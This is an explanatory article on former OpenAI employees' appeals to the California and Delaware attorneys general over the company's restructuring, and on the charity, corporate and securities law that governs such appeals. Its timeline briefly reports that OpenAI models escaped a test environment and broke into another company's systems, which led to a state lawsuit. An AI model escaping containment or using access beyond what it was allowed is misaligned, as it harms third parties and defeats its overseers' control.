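# Insider appeals to regulators over changes to AI companies' governance

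## OpenAI's structure and the insiders who objected to changing it

An insider appeal is a letter, petition, complaint or court brief in which current or former employees of a company ask a public authority to act on something the company is doing. The best-known appeals in the AI industry concern corporate governance, meaning who controls a company, what mission binds it and who owns its assets. The main case is OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. It started as a charity in 2015, and in October 2025 it completed a restructuring that put its business into a for-profit company with ordinary shareholders. Ten former employees and outside allies had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop an earlier version of that plan. An attorney general is a US state's chief law officer, whose duties include supervising charities for the public.

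OpenAI's mission concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". No such system existed when OpenAI wrote its founding documents. Much of the argument has therefore been about who should control and profit from technology the company still hoped to build.

### Four legal terms

A nonprofit has no owners. It may make large profits, but it cannot pay them out to anyone. A university, for example, might spend its surplus on new laboratories. A charitable nonprofit must also state its aim, called its charitable purpose, in its founding documents, and the law ties its assets to that aim. Money that donors gave for cancer research cannot go to an opera house.

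OpenAI's charitable purpose, according to its articles of incorporation, is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of ...". The former employees and their allies quoted that line at the head of their open letter, Not For Private Gain (2025). The legal scholar Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, remarks that this purpose could presumably cover any number of activities, investments and structures. That breadth helps explain how both sides of the dispute could claim to be defending the purpose.

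Fiduciary duty legally requires directors to act with loyalty and care for those they serve. A director who steers a contract to a relative's firm at an inflated price breaches it. Directors serve the shareholders in an ordinary company and the beneficiaries in a charity. The open letter relies on a 1991 Delaware ruling, *Oberly v. Kirby*, which describes a charity's directors as having "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets".

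A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The clothing company Patagonia and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic are both PBCs. A charity's purpose comes before any investor's return, but a PBC's directors may give up some of the public benefit for profit, as long as they weigh both.

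### Three structures in ten years

OpenAI began as a nonprofit research laboratory funded by donations, with no products or revenue. OpenAI (2024) reports that it received $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from co-founder Elon Musk, plus computing credits from cloud providers. The insiders' letter gives a slightly lower figure of $130.5 million. By 2019, OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the most capable AI would need far more computing power than donors could pay for. They estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion.

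OpenAI then set up a company under the nonprofit that could take investors' money but had to limit their returns. OpenAI (2019) described this as a "capped-profit" company, in which first-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in and any return beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the principles behind the mission, came first, even at the cost of their own stake. The company raised a little over $100 million at first and then $1 billion from Microsoft.

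Five years later OpenAI again wanted more capital than its structure could easily attract. On December 27, 2024, it announced a plan to turn the capped-profit company into a PBC with ordinary stock. The PBC would run and control the business, while the nonprofit would receive shares and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would become a rich foundation with no say over how OpenAI developed AI. This plan set off the insiders' appeals, and OpenAI never carried it out in that form. OpenAI (2025) announced on May 5 that the nonprofit would keep control, following talks with both attorneys general and "civic leaders".

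The third structure took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the PBC at closing, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. A warrant replaced the profit cap. It gives the Foundation the right to receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

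The Foundation controls the PBC through special shares, called Class N stock, which let it appoint and remove all the PBC's directors. Its 26% stake would not give it control of an ordinary company.

| Structure | Who controls it | Who profits | Whom the directors serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit (2015) | The nonprofit's board | Nobody; it has no owners | The charitable purpose, with humanity as the beneficiary |
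| Capped-profit company (2019) | The nonprofit's board | Investors and employees up to a cap; the nonprofit above it | The mission first, investors after it |
| OpenAI Group PBC (October 2025) | A board that the OpenAI Foundation appoints through Class N stock | All stockholders in proportion to their shares, with 26% for the Foundation | Stockholders, affected people and the mission in balance; the mission alone on safety and security |

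The word "control" covers two different powers in that table. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that under the 2019 structure the nonprofit could direct the company's management. Since October 2025 the Foundation has chosen the PBC's directors, who direct the company, and the Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require safety measures or halt a model's release. At closing, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board, so the Foundation's power to dismiss the PBC's directors was mostly a power its directors held over themselves.

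The change in who profits is harder to assess. If OpenAI earned moderate returns, a fixed quarter of the company could well be worth more to the Foundation than the profits above the old cap. The Foundation might have received far more under the old arrangement if OpenAI built AGI and made enormous profits. OpenAI has not published full details of the caps or the warrant, so outsiders cannot say how large profits would have to be for the old arrangement to pay more.

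### Why Delaware and California

OpenAI incorporated in Delaware in 2015, so Delaware law defines what its directors owe and to whom. Under that law, the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, because a charity has no shareholders who could sue a careless board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

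California claims jurisdiction because OpenAI has its headquarters and holds charitable assets there. The state's charity law covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. The memorandum that the California Attorney General's Office (2025) signed with OpenAI records both points. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy two elected officials, Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California, before it could safely restructure.

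Jennings and Bonta had both opened inquiries before the insiders published their open letter. Jennings began a review on October 9, 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert. In October 2025, the California Attorney General's Office published *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), in which Bonta described an investigation lasting "the last year and a half." That would put its start in about the spring of 2024.

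### How the insiders appealed, and about what

Some of the first objections were public criticism. Within a day of the December 2024 announcement, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, warned of "red flags" in the plan and asked how voting rights would be divided, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). An appeal goes further by asking someone with legal power to act, and insiders can make one in several ways.

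The open letter Not For Private Gain reached the two attorneys general in April 2025 and became public some days later. More than 30 people signed it, but only ten had worked at OpenAI. The rest were law professors, economists, AI researchers and advocates, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* names three principal authors. One of them, the lawyer Page Hedley, worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; the other two were not insiders.

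A confidential complaint goes only to an agency. It suits a current employee who has documents to show and could lose their job. Such a complaint may never become public, so any count of insider appeals includes only those that have.

In April 2025, former employees filed a court brief supporting Musk's lawsuit to block the restructuring. People who file such a brief are not parties to the case. They offer the court information or argument, which it may ignore. They also become associated, at least in the public's view, with whoever brought the suit, and Musk by then owned a competing AI company. Hinton welcomed the open letter partly because it was an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk".

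Lastly, insiders can write to a committee of the company's own board. Three safety researchers did so in October 2026, a week after OpenAI fired them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* asked the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies to protect employees' freedom to raise concerns and to work with outside safety experts. According to Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. A board committee is not a public authority, and a letter to one cannot compel anything. But this committee can stop a model's release, which the attorneys general have no direct power to do under their October 2025 settlement with OpenAI.

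The complaints concerned control, mission and assets, and people who shared one did not always share the others. The April letter was mainly about control, and argued that no payment could make up for losing it. That same month, a separate coalition of more than 50 California nonprofit leaders, who were not insiders, petitioned Bonta about assets because they wanted the nonprofit to get full value for what it gave up. When OpenAI conceded in May that the nonprofit would stay in control, Hedley told Frazier that the announcement had "little impact" on the insiders' concerns, because the new company would still have no legal obligation to put the public's interest ahead of profit. This complaint about mission became the center of a second letter from a smaller group.

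### Main events, December 2024 to November 2026

- December 27, 2024: OpenAI announces its plan for a PBC outside the nonprofit's control.
- April 11, 2025: Supporters of Musk's suit ask the federal court for permission to file a brief.
- April 2025: Ten former employees and their allies send the open letter to Bonta and Jennings.
- May 5, 2025: OpenAI says that the nonprofit will keep control.
- May 12, 2025: Hedley and a smaller group send the attorneys general a second letter.
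- October 27–28, 2025: The attorneys general agree not to object, on conditions, and OpenAI completes the restructuring.
- June 12, 2026: New York's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI on behalf of 42 states, as Harvey (2026) reports in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*.
- July 21, 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems.
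- September 2026: Not For Private Gain (2026) publishes a review of how OpenAI has kept the conditions.
- October 2026: The three fired safety researchers write to the Safety and Security Committee.
- October 31, 2026: Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty House Democrats have asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.
- November 16, 2026: California sues the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the security incidents, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*.

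The insiders argue that a charity may not give up control of AGI at any price. OpenAI says its mission needs capital that only a conventional company can raise. The attorneys general maintain that binding conditions protect the public. Some of their critics say the conditions are too weak, and others say two state officials should never have been given the decision.

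## What regulators can do about a change of governance

Bonta and Jennings could investigate OpenAI's restructuring and sue if they disliked what they found, but they had no formal veto. Neither California's nor Delaware's general charity law requires a nonprofit to get permission before it reorganizes a subsidiary. The threat of a lawsuit still matters to a company that needs outside money, because investors are reluctant to put billions of dollars into a deal that a state may ask a court to undo.

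Federal agencies and consumer protection law offer other tools, but these mostly concern what a company tells people. Only charity law deals directly with who may control a charity's assets and for what purpose.

### California's charity law

The main California statute is the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which starts at section 12580 of the Government Code. Section 12598 gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, making charities comply with their articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets. Section 12582.1 extends the act to out-of-state nonprofits such as OpenAI.

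In California's nonprofit law, a "public benefit corporation" is a charity, whereas a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company. When the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) refers to the office's duty to protect assets held by "public benefit corporations", the term means charities.

The attorney general can open an investigation without a complaint or a judge's permission. Section 12588 allows the office to examine a charity's transactions and relationships to find out whether it is carrying out its stated purpose. The office can order agents, trustees, beneficiaries and other people to testify under oath and hand over records, and section 12589 gives such an order the force of a subpoena. Insiders who have no documents of their own can still help at this stage because they know which records exist and who wrote them.

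Section 5913 of the California Corporations Code also requires a charity to give the attorney general 20 days' notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets outside its normal activities. The charity does not have to wait for approval, whereas nonprofit hospitals need the attorney general's written consent under section 5914 before they sell or hand over control. Section 5913 is written for nonprofits incorporated in California, so it was less certain to apply to OpenAI than the attorney general's investigative powers were. The October 2025 memorandum addressed this by contractually requiring the OpenAI Foundation to give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission or a weakening of the Class N stock. The notice period does not start until the notice contains all the material facts.

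If an investigation finds a breach, section 12591 of the Government Code lets the attorney general take the charity to court. Under section 5142 of the Corporations Code, the court can order that a breach of charitable trust be stopped or corrected, and can award damages. A judge may also remove directors under section 5223 for fraud, dishonesty, gross abuse of authority or breach of certain duties. Section 12596 of the Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust or recover its property. Private plaintiffs have far less time, which worked against Elon Musk in his suit.

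California's courts have read charitable purposes fairly strictly. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a charity that ran a hospital wanted to lease it out and spend the rent on free clinics for the poor. Although the clinics may well have been a better use of the money, the court held that the charity existed to run a hospital and could not abandon that purpose. *Not For Private Gain* cited the case against OpenAI's December 2024 plan for a nonprofit devoted to health, education and science.

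### Delaware and *Oberly v. Kirby*

Delaware has no general equivalent of California's 20-day notice rule, and Jennings's authority rests largely on case law. The leading case is *Oberly v. Kirby*, which the Delaware Supreme Court decided in 1991. Charles Oberly, then the state's attorney general, had challenged an exchange of stock between a family foundation and members of the family that ran it.

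The court based the "special duty" of a charity's directors on the charity's limited purpose. It also concluded from that purpose that an act is contrary to the charity's certificate of incorporation, and therefore *ultra vires* (beyond the corporation's legal powers), if it poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals or jeopardizes its assets. Such an act does not bind the charity.

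The rule for charities is stricter than the one for ordinary companies. When an executive makes a deal with their own company, approval by directors with no stake in it usually protects the deal from challenge. In *Oberly*, the court said that such approval could not save a transaction that clearly threatened a charity's purpose or assets.

However, Oberly lost. The court found the exchange of stock fair and said judges should not second-guess the wisdom of valid decisions by a charity's directors any more than they would in a business. Both sides of the OpenAI dispute could therefore cite the ruling. The directors had no power to give up control of AGI if doing so was a palpable threat to the mission, but a court should have left the decision to them if it was one reasonable way of paying for the mission. OpenAI dropped the plan before any judge ruled on the question.

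If Jennings had sued, she could have asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to block or reverse the transaction. Section 124 of the state's General Corporation Law lets the attorney general seek an order against unauthorized corporate business, and section 284 lets the office ask the court to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers. Revocation would be a drastic way to protect a charity's beneficiaries, and it is hard to imagine Jennings using it against OpenAI.

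The Delaware attorney general's office reviewed OpenAI's plan for a year. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, it hired independent counsel and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the transaction. The review covered whether the nonprofit kept control and was treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. It ended with a "Statement of No Objection", which is narrower than an approval. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a still narrower commitment, agreeing not to object on the condition that OpenAI had given his office accurate information and left out nothing material.

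### What states have obtained before

The largest precedents come from health insurance. Many Blue Cross plans began as nonprofits, and in the 1990s several became for-profit companies. State regulators then had to decide what the public should get in return.

In 1993, Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks. It sold about a fifth of WellPoint to the public and kept the rest, and at first it set aside nothing for charity. The California Department of Corporations, which licensed health plans, allowed the restructuring on those terms, but consumer groups and legislators objected. When Blue Cross later asked to complete its conversion to a for-profit company, the department insisted that the full value of the nonprofit go to charity.

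The final deal closed in May 1996 and worked roughly as follows:

- WellPoint paid a special dividend of $995 million to its shareholders. Blue Cross's 80% share came to about $800 million.
- WellPoint bought Blue Cross's remaining commercial business for $235 million.
- Blue Cross gave up its WellPoint shares, which were worth about $2 billion.

The total of around $3 billion, essentially everything the charity had owned, endowed two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. California later wrote the principle into section 1399.72 of the Health and Safety Code, which requires a converting nonprofit health plan to set aside its fair market value for charitable purposes.

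In the Blue Cross case, the state had two advantages that Bonta and Jennings lacked with OpenAI. It could withhold approval that Blue Cross legally needed, and shares in its subsidiary WellPoint already had a market price. OpenAI's nonprofit was harder to value because much of what it owned was a claim on profits above a cap that OpenAI might never reach.

The Blue Cross deal also protected only the money. The foundations had to sell down their WellPoint stock over several years and had little influence over how the company treated its customers. The deal was an encouraging precedent for people concerned about OpenAI's assets, but it offered much less to the former employees, who wanted the nonprofit to keep control.

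In 2002, the charitable trust behind the Milton Hershey School planned to sell its controlling interest in the Hershey chocolate company. Pennsylvania's attorney general won an injunction, and the trust abandoned the sale. Not For Private Gain points out in its letter that the court thought even a premium for control would not adequately replace what the trust was giving up. The analogy to an AI developer is loose, because Hershey's trust had a school to run and a town that depended on the company. But the case shows that a charity's control of a business can have value that the sale price leaves out.

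### What moving control to a PBC takes away

If a charity's directors release a dangerous product because it will make money, an attorney general can sue them for putting profit ahead of the charitable purpose. The attorney general has no such claim against directors of an independent public benefit corporation who make the same decision.

Delaware's PBC statute, in sections 361 to 368 of the General Corporation Law, leaves enforcement to stockholders. Section 365 imposes the balancing duty, but under it directors owe no duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. A decision satisfies the balancing duty if the directors were informed and disinterested and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it, a test few decisions would fail.

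Section 367 also limits which stockholders can sue over how directors strike this balance. They must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At the valuation used when OpenAI restructured, about $500 billion, a 2% stake was worth about $10 billion. Employees and former employees hold a good deal of OpenAI stock, and a large enough group could in principle pool its shares to qualify. A listing would make this far easier by lowering the threshold to $2 million. Even so, people with that much stock have a reason to care about its price, and the statute gives no one a right to sue purely as a member of the public.

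Section 366 requires a PBC to report on its public benefit, but only every two years and only to stockholders. A PBC can also drop its public benefit by an ordinary stockholder vote, unless its charter provides otherwise.

Under the December 2024 plan, OpenAI's nonprofit would have remained a charity under the supervision of both attorneys general, who could have checked whether it invested its money prudently and made suitable grants. But the people developing AI would have worked for a separate company outside that supervision. The former employees meant this when they told Bonta and Jennings that the restructuring would undermine the officials' own power.

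The structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025 preserves part of the power that attorneys general have over a charity that runs a laboratory directly. The OpenAI Foundation must approve any change to the mission of the public benefit corporation (PBC), and the Foundation's directors still owe their duty to that mission. An attorney general who objected to something the PBC did could sue those directors for failing to use their powers. California could also sue for breach of its memorandum with OpenAI, which requires disputes to be heard in the San Francisco Superior Court. Both routes are less direct than supervising a charity that runs the laboratory, and the first would require proof that the Foundation's directors had breached their own duty.

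### Why insiders can only ask

To bring a lawsuit, a person needs standing, meaning a legally recognized stake in the dispute. Knowing about wrongdoing or having helped build the company does not give someone standing.

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code allows suits over a breach of charitable trust by the charity itself or one of its members, an officer, a director, someone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or the attorney general. It does not list ordinary employees, but the attorney general can grant a private person "relator status", which allows that person to sue with the state's authorization. An insider using this route would have to persuade the attorney general first.

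Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court let a minority of the trustees sue to stop the college from becoming a conventional medical school. The court reasoned that attorneys general could not watch every charity and that people with a "sufficient special interest" could help. It worried that suits from the general public would harass charities, but trustees were few and had a duty to manage the college.

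A later case, in 2005, strengthened donors' position. A donor had endowed a professorship in heart surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, on terms that the university failed to meet. The university argued that only the attorney general could object, but an appeals court allowed the donor to sue.

Former employees do not fit well into any of these groups. They did not give OpenAI money on stated terms, and they no longer have any part in running it. A researcher who accepted lower pay because of the mission could argue that they have a special interest in it, but that would be a new kind of claim. An insider with a seat on the nonprofit's board would have been in a much stronger position. The former employees could file a brief in Musk's case only because people who file such briefs do not need standing of their own.

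An attorney general can decide not to act on a well-argued letter, and courts rarely interfere with that choice. The office has limited staff and many charities to supervise, and its elected head has reasons to care about more than charity law. The California Attorney General's memorandum opens with a list of OpenAI's benefits to the state, including thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic impact. These benefits have no bearing on whether a restructuring serves OpenAI's charitable purpose. Insiders who write to an attorney general therefore have to persuade the office that action is both legally sound and worth the effort.

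### How far a private suit got: *Musk v. OpenAI*

Unlike the former employees, Musk had donated about $38 million to OpenAI. He sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman in federal court in August 2024. Microsoft was also a defendant. The case tested whether a private person could challenge a change of governance that an attorney general might decline to challenge.

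Some of Musk's 26 original claims sought to recover money for the nonprofit, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed them because he had no standing to sue on its behalf. In March 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused his request to halt the restructuring before trial, although it offered to speed up the core claims. The judge wrote, however, that if Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs", as Fortune (2025) reported.

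Lawyers disagreed about how promising Musk's claim was. The law professor Joseph Grundfest told Local News Matters that the court saw potential merit in it but needed more evidence. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune that a donor without a binding contract could not control a nonprofit's decision to convert, just as parents cannot choose their grown child's career.

OpenAI (2025) asked for judgment without a trial that October, arguing that Musk lacked standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. The judge rejected this in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), holding that a donor who attaches specific terms to a gift can sue to enforce them. Musk said he had given on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit. Whether he had attached those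 terms was a disputed fact, so it had to go to trial. The judge also dismissed the objection that much of his money had passed through donor-advised funds, which legally own a donor's contributions and pass them on to charities at the donor's suggestion. She reasoned that accepting this objection would make the terms of many charitable gifts unenforceable.

Musk had sought more than $100 billion for himself in January 2026, but in April, three weeks before trial, he instead asked the court to send any recovered gains to the nonprofit, remove Altman from its board and undo the October 2025 restructuring. OpenAI (2026) objected that this was once again a claim on the nonprofit's behalf. It also pointed out that section 5223 allows only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general to seek a director's removal. It argued that court supervision of its future business would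 displace the attorneys general, who had spent over a year reviewing the restructuring. OpenAI thus defended the authority of the officials who had investigated it, perhaps because it preferred their oversight to court supervision requested by a competitor.

A win for Musk could have sent up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. The official finding, quoted in *How Musk Might Defeat the Statute of Limitations Defense* (Subburam, 2026), was that the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a suit, barred his claims for "Breach of Charitable Trust and Restitution based on Unjust Enrichment". The verdict was advisory, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, so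 the decision belonged to the judge. She accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims "as untimely" (Fortune, 2026).

Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim. Because he sued in August 2024, the claim had to rest on a breach that he discovered, or should have discovered, no earlier than August 2021. He said the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI replied that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Altman had sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018, but Musk did not answer.

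The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concluded that private individuals are a poor means of enforcing nonprofit governance. The case partly supports this, since Musk had more money than almost any other possible plaintiff and still lost because he sued too late. But the same deadline would not have stopped California's attorney general, who was not a party and has ten years to sue. Under that rule, a claim arising from the 2019 restructuring could remain open until 2029.

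### Federal agencies and consumer law

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. Its antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers false or misleading statements in the sale of any company's securities, including those of private companies. The SEC's powers grow when a company seeks a stock-market listing, as OpenAI had done by June 2026. The company must then file a registration statement describing its business, its risks and the rights attached to its shares. If that statement is materially false or incomplete, the SEC can issue a stop order, which suspends the registration and prevents the sale. Insiders can therefore bring the SEC complaints they have already raised elsewhere. For example, a claim that a safety committee does little in practice might matter to investors as well as to the public. However, the SEC does not judge whether a governance structure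 is wise, so a company may give its charity very little power as long as it describes the arrangement honestly.

The SEC also protects its own sources. Rule 21F-17(a) forbids anyone to "take any action to impede an individual from communicating directly" with its staff about a possible securities violation. The ban expressly includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The SEC does not have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In the first such case, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a confidentiality form that threatened employees with discipline if they discussed internal investigations without permission. Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 in 2023 because its severance agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements with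 its clients.

OpenAI insiders relied on this rule in a 2024 complaint about the company's employment agreements. The rule would not have covered their April 2025 letter, because that letter went to two attorneys general, not the SEC, and concerned a charity's purpose, which is not necessarily a securities matter.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a company sold a product by claiming that an independent board had reviewed its safety, and no such review took place, the FTC might have a case. A broken promise about corporate structure is harder to fit into this test, since most people do not consider the developer's governance when choosing a chatbot. An FTC case usually ends in an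 order to stop the practice, with civil penalties if the company later violates the order. A 2021 Supreme Court decision also made it harder for the FTC to recover consumers' money directly through the courts.

Moving from a genuine charity to a PBC brings an organization under the FTC Act, which generally covers only corporations that operate for their own profit or that of their members. The move has the opposite effect on oversight by attorneys general.

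State consumer law works in a similar way. California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200) covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Because it covers "unlawful" practices, the attorney general can use it against a business that breaks another law. A court can order the practice to stop and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, which can add up quickly for a product with millions of users. Local prosecutors can also use the law, as can private individuals who have lost money or property because of the practice. An attorney general can apply it to a company that has never been a charity. Other states have comparable laws, but these laws would rarely give an attorney general grounds to decide who should control a company.

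| Tool | Trigger | Strongest remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California charity supervision | Doubt that a charity active in the state is serving its purpose | Court order to stop or reverse a breach; removal of directors | Most charities need only give notice, and the attorney general may decline to act |
| Delaware charity law under *Oberly v. Kirby* | A threat to the charity's purpose or assets | A ruling that the act is void; in extreme cases, loss of the charter | Courts defer to directors' valid decisions |
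| California's rules on health plan conversions | A nonprofit health plan wants to become for-profit | Refusal, or an endowment equal to the plan's full value | Applies only to health plans |
| Suit over a PBC's balancing duty | Directors fail to weigh the public benefit | Court order against the directors' decision | Only stockholders with 2%, or $2 million in a listed company, can sue |
| Donor's suit | Breach of terms attached to a gift | Recovery of wrongful gains | The donor must prove the terms and sue within three years |
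| SEC disclosure rules | False or misleading statements to investors | Stop order on a share offering; financial penalties | Weak governance is lawful if the company discloses it |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | An attempt to keep someone from contacting the SEC | Financial penalty and changes to agreements | Covers only communications with the SEC about securities violations |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Unfair or deceptive practices by a business | Binding order, with penalties for later violations | Broken promises about governance may not mislead consumers |
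| State consumer law | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices | Court order; in California, up to $2,500 per violation | Rarely reaches the question of who controls a company |

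## The insiders' case for stopping the change

Former employees had no clear standing to sue OpenAI, so they tried to persuade Bonta and Jennings to act. Their open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, went to both offices on April 17, 2025. The group published it six days later and also sent it to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*). The signatories wanted to stop the plan OpenAI had announced in December 2024.

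### Who signed

The published list names ten former OpenAI employees: Page Hedley, Scott Aaronson, Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Ryan Lowe, Girish Sastry, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. They worked there at various times between 2017 and 2024. Goldman reported nine former employees, apparently because the article's list omits Hedley, but the Associated Press story in Newsday reported Hedley and nine others.

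The outside allies supplied much of the legal and economic expertise. They included the economist Luigi Zingales and the law professors Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Michael Dorff of UCLA, who has written a book on public benefit corporations. Other outside signatories were the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell, the former Facebook employee Arturo Béjar, and civil-society groups including the Center for Humane Technology and NETWORK, a Catholic social justice lobby.

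### The argument

Put as premises and a conclusion, the signatories' case runs as follows:

1. OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue it.
2. Control of the company is the nonprofit's main means of achieving that purpose.
3. No sale price could buy the nonprofit an equally good means.
4. A competitive advantage for OpenAI is not in itself a benefit to humanity, so it is not a sufficient reason to give up control.
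5. Therefore the nonprofit's directors may not give up control, and the attorneys general should stop them from doing so.

To support their reading of OpenAI's purpose, the signatories quote its president, Greg Brockman, who said in 2019 that the "true mission" was for AGI to go well for humanity, whoever built it. They also cite the OpenAI Charter, under which the mission would be fulfilled if OpenAI's work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This commitment would make little sense if OpenAI's purpose were to build AGI itself.

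The evidence on control also comes largely from OpenAI's leaders. In 2019, when someone asked Brockman online why OpenAI had not become a PBC, he replied that it needed custom rules, including a fiduciary duty to the Charter and full control by the nonprofit. Five years later, OpenAI proposed to become a PBC.

The signatories ask readers to imagine that a charity devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology controlled the Manhattan Project in 1943. If the charity sold that control to a business and spent the money on other good causes, they argue, it would abandon its purpose when control mattered most. They add that under OpenAI's plan, the nonprofit would exchange its existing claim on profits for shares of similar value and apparently get nothing extra for giving up control of the company.

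OpenAI's main reason for the change was competition. It had told the court in Elon Musk's lawsuit that its competitors could offer investors and staff ordinary equity, while its own structure made both harder to attract. The signatories replied that OpenAI had accepted this disadvantage when it chose the structure. They argued that speeding up OpenAI would help its mission only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI reaching AGI before its competitors, which they doubted. They cited press reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests and had not given its AGI safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised. In their view, the best reason to prefer OpenAI over a competitor was the nonprofit's duty to humanity, which the restructuring would remove. To address the danger of a Chinese company reaching AGI first, they suggested that OpenAI could share its computing power, staff and technology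 with another American company or the US government.

The signatories also questioned whether OpenAI had to give up control to raise money. Investors had asked for a simpler capital structure, and OpenAI had pointed to its unfamiliar profit caps. Zingales went further, arguing in a separate statement quoted by Obsolete that capping returns "does not really constrain" fundraising. He probably understated the pressure, since investors could reportedly ask for billions of dollars back if OpenAI missed its restructuring deadlines. But the signatories were right that OpenAI could change the caps without giving up control. Its revised plan of May 2025 dropped the caps and kept the nonprofit in control, at least in name.

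### Six safeguards and two requests

The letter lists six safeguards that the restructuring put at risk. Most come from testimony that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave to the Senate in May 2023, and the stop-and-assist commitment comes from the Charter. The signatories believed all six were in place under the 2019 structure. The table shows how they assessed the December 2024 plan and, in their second letter, the plan OpenAI announced on May 5, 2025.

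| Safeguard | Kept under the December 2024 plan? | Kept under the May 2025 plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe a duty to the purpose that attorneys general can enforce | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Rumored no | No |
| Independent directors form a majority of the board | Unknown | Unknown |
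| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for humanity's benefit | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with and assist a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Unknown | Unknown |

"No by default" means Delaware law would not provide the safeguard, although OpenAI could write it into the new company's founding documents. The signatories warned that the December plan would eliminate "most, if not all" of these protections, but their own table lists only two definite losses.

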